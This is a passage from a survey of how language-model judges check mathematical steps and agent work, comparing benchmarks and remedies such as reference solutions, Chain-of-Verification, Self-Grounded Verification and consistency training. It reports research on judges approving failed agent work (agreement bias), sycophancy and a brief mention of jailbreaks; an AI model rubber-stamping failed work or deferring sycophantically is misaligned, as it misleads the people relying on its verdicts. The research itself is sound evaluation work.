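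F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model correctly locates the error, and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A judge that approves everything scores 0, because a is 0. GPT-3.5, which approved nearly everything in Ling and colleagues' early test, would score about 8% at best.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects ProcessBench results for many models. The first two columns of figures below are averages over ProcessBench's four problem sets, which range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics.

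| Model | Reasons at length first? | First wrong step named | Sound solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | No | 44% | 91% | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | No | 46% | 93% | 61.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | 69% | 74% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 82% | 95% | 87.9 |

GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 61.9. The early reasoning models did much better, although the two in the table improved in different ways. QwQ named the right step far more often than the ordinary models but also rejected many more sound solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini named the right step most often and also raised fewer false alarms. The models also differ in size and training, so long reasoning may not be the only cause. But o1-mini found 82% of the errors even though it, like the others, could see every step from the start, so seeing a step evidently doesn't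 prevent a model from checking it well.

Nobody seems to have published ProcessBench scores for the leading models of 2026. Recent papers mostly use it to evaluate small models trained specifically as checkers. Zhang and colleagues' larger checker, with 14 billion parameters, scores 75.8, well below o1-mini.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately give their checker a cue. Each prompt contains the checker's own earlier verdicts, with "correct" or "incorrect" beside every previous step, as well as all the later steps. They report that both additions helped. When the later steps were included, the share of cases in which the checker blamed the wrong step fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. Earlier verdicts can apparently help a model that has learned in training how to use them, provided they are reasonably accurate.

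Results on harder recent tests are less encouraging. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models judged 888 proofs of university-level theorems, all written by other models and checked by experts. The task differs from ProcessBench's because a proof can contain a harmless slip before its first serious error, so the judge has to decide whether the whole proof is valid and explain what is wrong with it. The benchmark also leaves out proofs that were easy to judge, which makes the scores lower than they would be on a typical sample.

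| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections, much as PedCoT did when it rejected the arccosine step. Opus 4.8 accepted nearly two thirds of the invalid proofs, even though it was the second-best model at writing proofs for undergraduate problems. It might be anchoring on the arguments in front of it, or might just have a strong tendency to answer "valid". The test can't distinguish these explanations because every judge saw the whole proof from the start.

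Approving whatever looks plausible is also a poor policy on hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled 1,860 steps that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics. Only 58% of the steps were correct, so the fact that a strong model wrote a step is weak evidence that the step is right. Similar tests exist outside mathematics, including *LSR-Ben* (2026), which asks for the first wrong step in scientific and logical reasoning.

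Reasoning for longer may do little to improve checking once a model already reasons at length. Kong and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at two levels of effort. At the higher level, its score for writing undergraduate proofs rose from 53.3 to 64.5, but its score for checking proofs, which combines the acceptance of valid ones with well-founded rejections, rose only from 63.6 to 64.9.

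## What other remedies have been tested, and how do they compare with hiding?

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort barely improved its checking of proofs, so researchers have also tried changing what the model sees and when it sees it. Some designs resemble two-stage prompting because the model has to commit to something before it reads the answer. Others leave the answer or the cue in view and try to reduce its influence with an instruction, several estimates or training. Almost none of these studies involve checking single steps, so their scores can't be ranked against PedCoT's or SelfCheck's. But the results within each study often show how much of the gain came from hiding.

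### Solving the problem before marking it

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noticed that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. (This is a different Zheng from the one behind ProcessBench.) They compared three ways of asking it to judge a pair of answers:

- The plain prompt shows the question and the two answers, and asks for a judgement.
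- The step-by-step prompt shows the same material, but tells the judge to answer the question independently before grading.
- The reference-guided method uses two requests. In the first, the judge solves the problem with no answers in view. The second shows the two answers along with the judge's own solution, as a reference.

The test gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weak models, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. A judgement counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

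| Prompt | Answers in view while the judge solves the problem? | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No separate solution | 14 |
| Step-by-step | Yes | 6 |
| Reference-guided | No | 3 |

The reference-guided method removed 11 failures, but the step-by-step prompt removed eight of them with the answers still in view. The difference between the six failures left by the step-by-step prompt and the three left by the reference-guided method could easily be chance, especially as the 20 judgements come from only ten questions. In PedCoT's arithmetic tests, the one-stage version also produced most of the improvement over a simpler prompt.

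The judge's written working is better evidence of anchoring than the counts. Zheng and colleagues report that even when the step-by-step prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem independently, it often made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was shown, which is what copying would produce.

The test counts only wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, so it can't show whether the reference also led GPT-4 to reject more right answers.

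A reference solution takes little compute because it depends only on the question. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the same 80 questions, so a judge could write one solution per question and use it for all six answers. PedCoT can't reuse its predictions across answers because each one depends on the earlier steps of a particular solution. But a reference for the whole problem mainly gives the judge the correct final answer. It is less useful for finding the wrong step when the solver has taken a different route.

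The Arena-Hard judge, which *JudgeBench* (2024) describes, also writes its own reference answer before it analyses two responses. It seems to do both in a single prompt. If so, it is closer to the step-by-step design, and the model can copy from the responses while writing its reference answer.

### Checking facts without the draft in view

In Chain-of-Verification, a model checks its own draft for false statements. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request for politicians born in New York:

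1. The model writes a draft, which includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to check it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago.
4. It rewrites the draft using those answers, and leaves Clinton out.

The third step can be done with or without the draft in view. In the "joint" form, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single request, with the draft still in the prompt. In the "two-step" form, the model answers the questions in a new request that contains only the questions. The "factored" form gives each question its own request, so that one wrong answer can't influence the next. The "factor+revise" form adds another request for each question, in which the model sees the draft beside the new answer and checks whether the two conflict.

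Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these forms with Llama 65B, a base model, on two kinds of list, questions with several answers, and short biographies. They scored the lists by precision, the share of listed names that are right, and the questions by F1, which combines precision with the share of right answers found. They scored the biographies by the percentage of facts that an automatic checker could confirm.

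| Form | Draft in view while answering? | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Questions with several answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | No checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | Yes | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | No | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | No | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | No | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

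Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, but on three of them the joint form, which leaves the draft visible, produced more than half of the improvement.

Some of these differences also rest on very few names. On the 56 Wikidata questions, the final lists from the joint form averaged 0.41 right names and 0.98 wrong ones per question, or about 23 right names out of 78 (0.29). The two-step form gives about 21 out of 59 (0.36). That gap means little with totals this small, so the agreement between the four tasks is more convincing than the result of any one task.

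The original Wikidata drafts had, on average, 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones per question. The two-step form removed about three quarters of the wrong names, but also about a third of the right ones.

#### Open questions and yes/no questions

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a visible claim. It compares questions that leave out the draft's claim, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", with questions that include it, such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" In the factored form, both versions hide the rest of the draft and use one request per question.

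On the Wikipedia lists, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint form, where the draft is visible with either type of question, precision was 0.15 for both. Anchoring on the claim would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of answering "yes". In some examples with ChatGPT, Dhuliawala and colleagues saw the model agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether the claim was right or wrong. The difference of 0.03 is also small for a test with 55 questions.

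#### The comparison request

On the biographies, moving from the joint to the factored form raised the score by 2.9 points. Adding the comparison request raised it by another 7.7 points, even though the model sees the draft when it makes the comparison. So on this task, an explicit comparison seems to have helped more than hiding did. Two-stage prompting always includes such a comparison, which is another reason to be careful about crediting its results to hiding the step.

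A comparison can also find conflicts that don't exist, as PedCoT's did with the arccosine step. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate their comparison with a draft saying that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The check question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. They write that the model should then detect an inconsistency, but the dates are consistent because Texas left Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later. A model that followed this example would remove a true statement.

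The factored forms need many more requests than the other forms. Counting the draft and the final rewrite, the joint form takes three requests and the two-step form takes four. With ten check questions, the factored form takes 13 and factor+revise takes 23.

### Describing success before seeing the work

A model that judges an agent reads a long record of actions, often with screenshots, and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found that such judges approve far too much failed work, a tendency they call agreement bias. It appeared in more than 13 model families and with more than 28 prompt designs, and some judges detected only half of the failures. Sampling more answers or training models to reason didn't remove the bias.

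Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, uses two requests. In the first, the model receives the task and a little context, such as the screen before the agent began, and describes in general terms what good work on the task would involve. In the second, it receives that description and the full record of the agent's actions, and gives a verdict.

One task is to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. A good description might say that the agent has to compare the prices of all the cases, check that its choice is opaque, and finish with that case in the cart. If the agent added the first case on the page, the judge has a written standard that the work doesn't meet.

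The method changes which information the model's output can depend on. Let *q* be the task, *s* the first screenshot, *τ* the record of the agent's actions, and *C* the instructions. An ordinary judge draws its verdict from

P(verdict | *q*, *τ*, *C*).

Self-Grounded Verification first draws a description, *k*, and then a verdict:

P(*k* | *q*, *s*, *C*), then P(verdict | *q*, *τ*, *C*, *k*).

Because the first expression doesn't include the later actions, the description can't bend to fit what the agent did.

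Andrade and colleagues report gains of up to 25 percentage points in detecting failures and up to 14 points in accuracy. The accuracy gain matters more, since a judge could detect more failures just by being stricter. Having the judge supervise agents as they worked also raised task completion by 9 points for a web agent, 5 points for an agent operating a desktop computer, and 8 points for a robot task.

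The description is much looser than PedCoT's prediction of the next step. An agent can sort the cases by price or look through all of them, and both routes fit the description of success. This avoids some of the trouble PedCoT has when the solver makes an unexpected but valid move. Ailooser description would be harder to apply to a single line of algebra, because a general description of good work wouldn't reveal that 6 had turned into 3.

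Writing down the criteria may help a judge even if it has already seen the agent's actions. To separate this benefit from the effect of hiding the actions, one could include the full record in the first request, ask for the same description, and leave the second request unchanged.

### Fresh attempts and audits of an earlier solution

If seeing a solution anchors a model, starting again from the problem alone should work better than checking the earlier attempt. He, Li and colleagues (2026) collected relevant data in *Beyond Correctness* while choosing problems to train a model on.

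In one experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 12,831 mathematics problems with its reasoning mode turned off. When it finished a solution but got the wrong answer, it had up to four more attempts. The first two were blind, with only the problem in the prompt. The next two were audits, with the failed solution in the prompt as well. The audit prompt contained instructions to search for errors, identify the earliest unreliable step, solve the problem again and compare the two solutions. It didn't include the fact that the earlier answer was wrong.

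He et al. report how many problems each attempt was the first to solve. Adding up these counts gives the number still unsolved before each attempt.

| Attempt | Earlier solution in view? | Still unsolved | Solved for the first time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First blind attempt | No | 4,441 | 529 | 11.9% |
| Second blind attempt | No | 3,912 | 249 | 6.4% |
| First audit | Yes | 3,663 | 229 | 6.3% |
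| Second audit | Yes | 3,434 | 59 | 1.7% |

The blind attempts solved 778 problems and the audits solved 288, but this isn't a fair comparison. The blind attempts always came first, so the audits covered only the problems that two blind attempts had failed to solve.

The success rate fell by almost half between the first blind attempt and the second, because the easier problems had already been solved. A third blind attempt would probably have done worse than 6.4%. The first audit solved 6.3% of the same remaining problems, so it may well have done better than another fresh start. Showing the model a wrong solution doesn't seem to have been a serious handicap here, and the instruction to look for errors may have made that solution useful.

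The steep fall to 1.7% in the second audit fits anchoring better. Two audits of the same failed solution are likely to be similar, in which case the second adds little. In pilot runs without random sampling, Qwen often read the wrong derivation, failed to spot the mistake, solved the problem again with nearly the same steps, and confirmed its wrong answer. He and colleagues added the blind attempts for this reason. But the problems left for the second audit were also the hardest, which could explain much of the fall.

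An experiment could test which should come first, a blind attempt or an audit, by starting half of the failed problems with each. It should also include problems the model solved correctly, because an audit could turn some of those right answers into wrong ones.

### Telling the model to ignore what it has read

Telling the model to ignore the suspicious material requires no additional requests to the model. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested this instruction and three other prompts on 12 questions from a game in which people predict everyday events. In one question, the model predicts the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on Sunday. The prompt gives the temperature at the same time last Sunday (68°F) and another player's prediction (60°F in one version and 76°F in the other).

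Researchers tested prompts that told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore the other player's prediction, think step by step, state general principles before answering, or reflect on their answer and correct it.

The table shows how far apart the model's answers were in the two versions, as a percentage of the distance between the two predictions. At 100%, the answers were as far apart as the predictions. The figures are averages over the 12 questions, calculated from the differences Lou and Sun report.

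| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 88% | 78% |
| Think step by step | 89% | 89% |
| State principles first | 92% | 85% |
| Ignore the prediction | 89% | 88% |
| Reflect and correct | 87% | 80% |

None of the four prompts made a useful difference. The averages for GPT-4o even went up, although with 12 questions this could be noise.

These questions are a harsh test, because the model can't work out next Sunday's weather and another person's prediction is real evidence. The wording of the instruction to ignore that prediction may also have made matters worse, because it made the prediction sound more authoritative. The instruction attributed it to a "PTF expert" (PTF is the game, Play the Future), whereas the prediction itself came with only a first name and the name of the game.

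Later results are less discouraging. Brown and colleagues found that a one-line warning helped a tool-using judge, which could rely on evidence it had examined for itself. A judge checking arithmetic is in a similar position, so an instruction might work better there than it did in the Ottawa weather example.

Lou and Sun had more success when they put both predictions in the same prompt. On the eight questions where one prediction was above GPT-4's original answer and the other was below it, the model returned to roughly that answer. When both predictions were on the same side, its answer stayed far from the original. On one such question, GPT-4 answered 16 without any prediction and 22 with both.

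This is hard to apply to a written step, because a number that is too high can be paired with one that is too low, but leaving out hypochlorite has no opposite. Anyone who knew the right answer well enough to place a suggestion on either side of it would also have little need for a judge.

#### Ignoring compared with not knowing

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) has a design that would be useful for studying step-checking. A model reads both sides of a dispute, knowing which side is the user's, and chooses one. Some prompts tell it not to be sycophantic, to ignore that one party is the user, or to answer as if it didn't know which party is the user. Another version labels the parties with letters, so the model doesn't know which one is the user.

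If an instruction to disregard information worked perfectly, the instructed model would choose the same side as the model that lacks the information. Researchers could run the same comparison with PedCoT's first request. One version would hide the target step, and another would show it with an instruction to disregard it while writing the analysis. Any difference between the two results would be the part of the effect that an instruction can't remove.

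Forensic scientists use a similar procedure to withhold information from human examiners. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a clear one from a suspect may start to see the suspect's features in the smudge. Under linear sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records the result before seeing the suspect's print. The record makes any later change of mind visible. In two-stage prompting, the target step corresponds to the suspect's print, and the model's independent analysis corresponds to the record. However, the examiner's first task is easier, because the examiner describes an existing print, while a model using PedCoT has to predict a step that could reasonably take several forms.

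### Asking for several estimates

Averaging people's repeated guesses at a quantity sometimes gives a more accurate estimate. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether a similar method works for language models. The prompt asks for five estimates in one reply, each weighted by how likely it is to be right, and a program then takes the weighted average.

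In one example, the model had to give the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%. When asked for a single number, it said 2%.

To test anchoring, Jhang used factual questions and put a number in the prompt that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt described it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The strength of the effect is

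anchoring index = ln(estimate with high anchor / estimate with low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

The high anchor was always 2.25 times the low one. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates also differed by a factor of 2.25.

| Model | Index with one estimate | Index with five estimates | High-anchor estimate relative to low-anchor estimate |
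|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.338 | from 2.15 times to 1.32 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 | from 1.03 times to 1.17 times |

(The last column is calculated from the average indices.)

Five estimates helped the small model a great deal, since its answers had matched the random number almost completely. The number had barely affected the larger model, and five estimates made that model more susceptible to it. Jhang treats both results as descriptive because neither comparison was planned in advance as a test for those models.

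The study included 45 such tests across several biases. Only one produced an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and that effect was harmful. When the prompt stated that something had happened and asked for its probability, gpt-oss-120b's answers were 10.7 points further from 100% with five estimates than with one.

A follow-up separated the request for weights from the arithmetic and found that the request caused the added error. On problems that involve updating a probability, asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 points. Averaging a given set of estimates with those weights instead of equally changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

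The five estimates aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the anchor and its earlier estimates in view. Separate requests would hide the earlier estimates, but each request would still contain the anchor. Averaging removes errors that differ from one attempt to the next, but an anchor pushes every attempt in the same direction.

### Training a model to answer alike with and without the cue

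Consistency training changes the model instead of the prompt. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simpler version, bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues and works as follows:

1. Give the model an ordinary question and save its reply.
2. Add a cue to the same question, such as a remark that suggests an answer.
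3. Train the model to give the saved reply when it sees the question with the cue.

The other version trains the model to have similar internal activations for both prompts, rather than to produce similar text. The two versions reduced sycophancy equally well, but the simpler, text-based version was better at preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

The first step of this recipe is a form of hiding, because the model writes its target reply without the cue. But the hiding happens once, during training, so users then need only one request.

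*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses similar pairs of prompts. A teacher model gets a multiple-choice question, and a student model gets the same question with a user's statement in favour of a wrong choice. The student trains on replies it generates during training, not on a fixed set of saved ones. The simpler kind of consistency training doesn't always prevent faulty reasoning. In one printed example, Qwen3-8B had already been through it but still produced an argument that inflation encourages households to save more, whereas the usual textbook answer is that inflation discourages saving.

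A model should ideally learn to resist bad cues and still use good ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested four training methods, and none achieved this. After training, cues influenced the models' answers less, whether the cues were right or wrong. The effect was mostly limited to cues placed before the answer options, as they were in training, and the circuit that carries a cue's influence remained. The experiments used models of 2 and 8 billion parameters that replied with a single letter, so larger models that reason in writing may learn more.

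*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be more consistent, but it cites a finding that such training can amplify sycophancy in models that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. This isn't very surprising, since two replies can agree and both be bad.

The recipe needs a change for step-checking. A user's remark is irrelevant to whether 7 × 8 is 56, so the answer should be the same with and without it. A verdict on a step has to depend on the step, so only the independent analysis that comes before the verdict should stay the same. One could save the analysis that a model writes in the first stage of two-stage prompting, then train it to write the same analysis with the step in view. If that worked, a single request could replace two, though the model would also learn to repeat any mistakes in the saved analyses.

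### What the remedies gain and cost

The gains in this table are in each study's own units, so their sizes can't be compared between rows. The last column shows the number of requests needed to check one piece of work.

| Remedy | What the model can't see, and when | Result | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-guided judge | The answers, while it solves the problem | 3 wrong answers accepted out of 20, against 14 with the plain prompt and 6 with the step-by-step prompt | 2, with the first reusable for other answers to the same question |
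| Chain-of-Verification, factored | The draft, while it answers check questions | Biography score of 63.7, against 60.8 with the draft in view | 3, plus 1 per check question |
| Chain-of-Verification, factor+revise | The draft, while it answers check questions | Biography score of 71.4 | 3, plus 2 per check question |
| Self-Grounded Verification | The agent's actions, while it describes success | Up to 25 points more failures detected, and up to 14 points higher accuracy | 2 |
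| Blind re-solving | The earlier solution, throughout the new attempt | 11.9% and then 6.4% of failed problems solved, with no fair comparison to audits | 1 per attempt |
| Instruction to ignore | Nothing | No improvement in GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 1 |
| Two opposing hints | Nothing | Answers close to the original on 8 of 12 questions | 1 |
| Five weighted estimates | Nothing | Much less anchoring in Qwen3-8B, more in gpt-oss-120b | 1 |
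| Consistency training | The cue, while it writes the replies used for training | Less influence from wrong cues and from right ones | 1, after training |

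## When does the independent first stage mislead the judge?

In most remedies that hide the step, the model also writes something in its place. If what it writes is wrong, the judge may reject a good step or pass a bad one, and hiding the step doesn't prevent this. A small calculation shows when to expect each mistake.

### A worked example with 100 steps

Suppose a judge uses two-stage prompting to check 100 steps, 20 of which are wrong. Its first-stage analysis is right 90% of the time. When the analysis and the step are both wrong, they contain the same mistake half the time. The judge compares the two perfectly, so it flags a step exactly when the step differs from the analysis.

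On the 80 correct steps, the analysis is wrong 8 times. It differs from the step in all 8 cases, so the judge raises 8 false alarms. On the 20 wrong steps, the analysis is wrong twice. In one case, it repeats the author's mistake, so the two match and the judge misses the error. In the other, it contains a different mistake, and the judge flags the step by luck.

Assuming the same 90% accuracy on the wrong steps is optimistic, because authors tend to make mistakes where the problem is hard. If the analysis is right on 60% of those 20 steps, it is wrong on 8, and on 4 of those 8 it repeats the author's mistake.

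| Out of 100 steps | Analysis right on 90% of all steps | Analysis right on only 60% of the wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps passed | 72 | 72 |
| Correct steps flagged (false alarms) | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong steps flagged, with a right analysis | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong steps flagged, with a wrong analysis | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong steps missed | 1 | 4 |

Let C be the number of correct steps and W the number of wrong ones. If the analysis is right on a share a of the correct steps and a share b of the wrong ones, and a share s of its errors on wrong steps repeat the author's, then

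false alarms = C(1 − a), and misses = W(1 − b)s.

Any wrong analysis of a correct step causes a false alarm, so the number of false alarms depends on how accurate the first stage is. The judge misses an error only when the analysis makes the same mistake as the step's author. With s = 0, the judge would miss nothing even if the first stage were poor. With s = 1, the judge in the last column would miss 8 errors instead of 4.

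The value of one half for s is invented, and the real value may be much higher. Jin and colleagues tested models on questions about medical images. After a wrong answer, about three quarters of the models' second answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. That suggests s is roughly 0.8, and the judge in the last column would then miss about 6 errors instead of 4.

The total number of steps the judge passes may not reveal these errors. In the table, the judge passes 73 steps in the first case and 76 in the second, when 80 are correct. The judge is worse in the second case, but its total is closer to 80 because its extra misses partly cancel its false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, keep the two kinds of error separate for a similar reason. In their example, a judge with fixed error rates overstates the share of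 correct responses when that share is low and understates it when it is high. The problem is worse when a judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for.

### How false alarms add up over a solution

A solution fails if PedCoT fails any of its steps. If PedCoT wrongly fails each correct step with probability 2%, independently of the others, a correct solution with n steps passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 90% for five steps and 78% for twelve.

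Both lengths are realistic. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used flawed solutions from two collections, with a median length of five steps in VtG, which consists of school word problems, and twelve in PRM800K. At the worked example's false-alarm rate of 10% a step, a judge would pass only 59% of correct five-step solutions and 28% of correct twelve-step ones. To pass 90% of the correct twelve-step solutions, it would need a rate below 0.9% a step.

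PedCoT with GPT-4 rejected 27% of the correct competition solutions. A 2.6% chance of wrongly rejecting each step would produce roughly that rate over twelve steps.

False alarms also make it harder to find the first error in a flawed solution. In PRM800K, the median position of that error is step 5, so the judge typically has to accept four correct steps first. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, it would wrongly flag one of those four about 8% of the time. With a rate of 10%, it would do so about 34% of the time.

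In practice, false alarms probably cluster in difficult solutions, so the judge would reject fewer correct solutions than if they were spread evenly. If the false-alarm rate were 8% per step in a quarter of the solutions and zero in the rest, the average would still be 2%, but 84% of correct twelve-step solutions would pass instead of 78%. The rejected solutions would mostly be to hard problems, where a reliable judge is most useful.

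### A wrong analysis can become the new anchor

The reference-guided judge of Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compares answers with a solution that GPT-4 wrote without seeing them, so its first stage is much like PedCoT's. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined 40 of these solutions to mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question was to find the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0, and concluded that the points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a judge that trusted this reference would reject every correct answer.

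Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from six models, mostly to questions about business and finance, to measure the effect of references. Three analysts labelled each response as correct or incorrect. Five models then judged the responses, with different kinds of reference in the prompt. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

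Overall agreement was 0.69 when the judges were given a human-written reference, 0.46 when they were given none and 0.21 when they were given a wrong one. Wrong references made the judges reject many more correct responses but accept few incorrect ones, as we would expect from the worked example. Unrelated references, taken from other questions, did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can do more harm than an obviously useless one.

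Part of the damage comes from the judge following its instructions. If the prompt presents a wrong answer as the reference, following them means rejecting everything that differs from it. Two-stage prompting has the same weakness, especially when the second prompt calls the first-stage analysis "correct", as PedCoT's does.

Krumdick and colleagues also had the judges write their own references, which is closer to two-stage prompting. The table shows agreement when the judge chose the better of two responses, split by whether the judge could answer the question itself.

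| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own reference | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own reference | Couldn't answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

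All five judges did better with their own reference on questions they could answer. On questions they couldn't answer, four did worse and one stayed the same. Most of these drops are small compared with their margins of error, so it is safer to conclude only that a judge's own reference doesn't help on questions it can't answer. The results were more mixed when the judges graded one response at a time, which is closer to checking a step. On the questions they couldn't answer, Llama and Qwen then agreed slightly more with the analysts when they had their own references, and the other three agreed slightly less.

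#### Can the judge overrule its own analysis?

In the second stage, a judge could in principle recognise a bad analysis and ignore it. Krumdick and colleagues found some cases in which a judge identified a wrong reference and still graded the response correctly. More often, when a judge accepted a response despite a wrong reference, it had made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the response agreed with the reference when it did not.

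In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026; a different Lee from the one above) studied when judges ignore a reference. They asked 13 models to grade responses to factual questions by a reference answer, whether or not it was correct, and then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often used its own knowledge instead. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

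Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge ignores the reference, but a judge with a wrong first-stage analysis would do better to ignore that analysis. It is least likely to do so in this case. When the wrong reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, judges followed it almost as reliably as they followed a correct one. A first-stage analysis comes from the same model and will usually match the answer the model would give anyway, so the model is unlikely to reject it in the second stage. GPT-5's results also suggest that newer models may be more likely to follow a wrong analysis, even when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

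### Valid steps that the first stage didn't expect

The judge can raise a false alarm even when both the analysis and the step are correct. A valid step may take a different route from the analysis or leave out something the analysis predicted, as the arccosine step did. The worked example doesn't show this problem because a correct analysis always matches a correct step there.

There seems to be no direct count of how often the first stage misleads the judge in step-checking. The closest figures come from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), in which a language model judged GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official ones, and human raters checked its verdicts. The raters accepted 72% of the answers, but the judge had rejected about 15% of these. It had passed only about 3% of the answers the raters rejected. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but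 less specific. A line of algebra can likewise be right but less complete than the model's prediction, though it may also differ in ways that a legal answer can't.

Srivatsa and colleagues give an example of two solutions that are hard to compare, for a problem about the number of kitchens in a space station. The reference solution calculates the answer directly in three steps, whereas the student takes six and introduces an unknown, x. The student's fourth step is the first to produce an intermediate quantity that matches one in the reference. A judge can see that the final answers differ, but it can't compare the solutions line by line and stop at the first difference.

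### A reference that follows the student's method

To make the comparison easier, Srivatsa and colleagues gave a model the problem, the reference solution and the student's solution, and asked it to rewrite the student's solution by changing only the parts that were wrong. In a second request, they showed it the student's solution beside the corrected version and asked it to name the first wrong step.

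The experiment covered six models, using 1,002 flawed solutions from VtG and 2,077 from PRM800K. The figures show the percentage of solutions in which the model correctly identified the step with the error. Random guessing would score about 18% on VtG and 10% on PRM800K.

| Model | VtG: no reference | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
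|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

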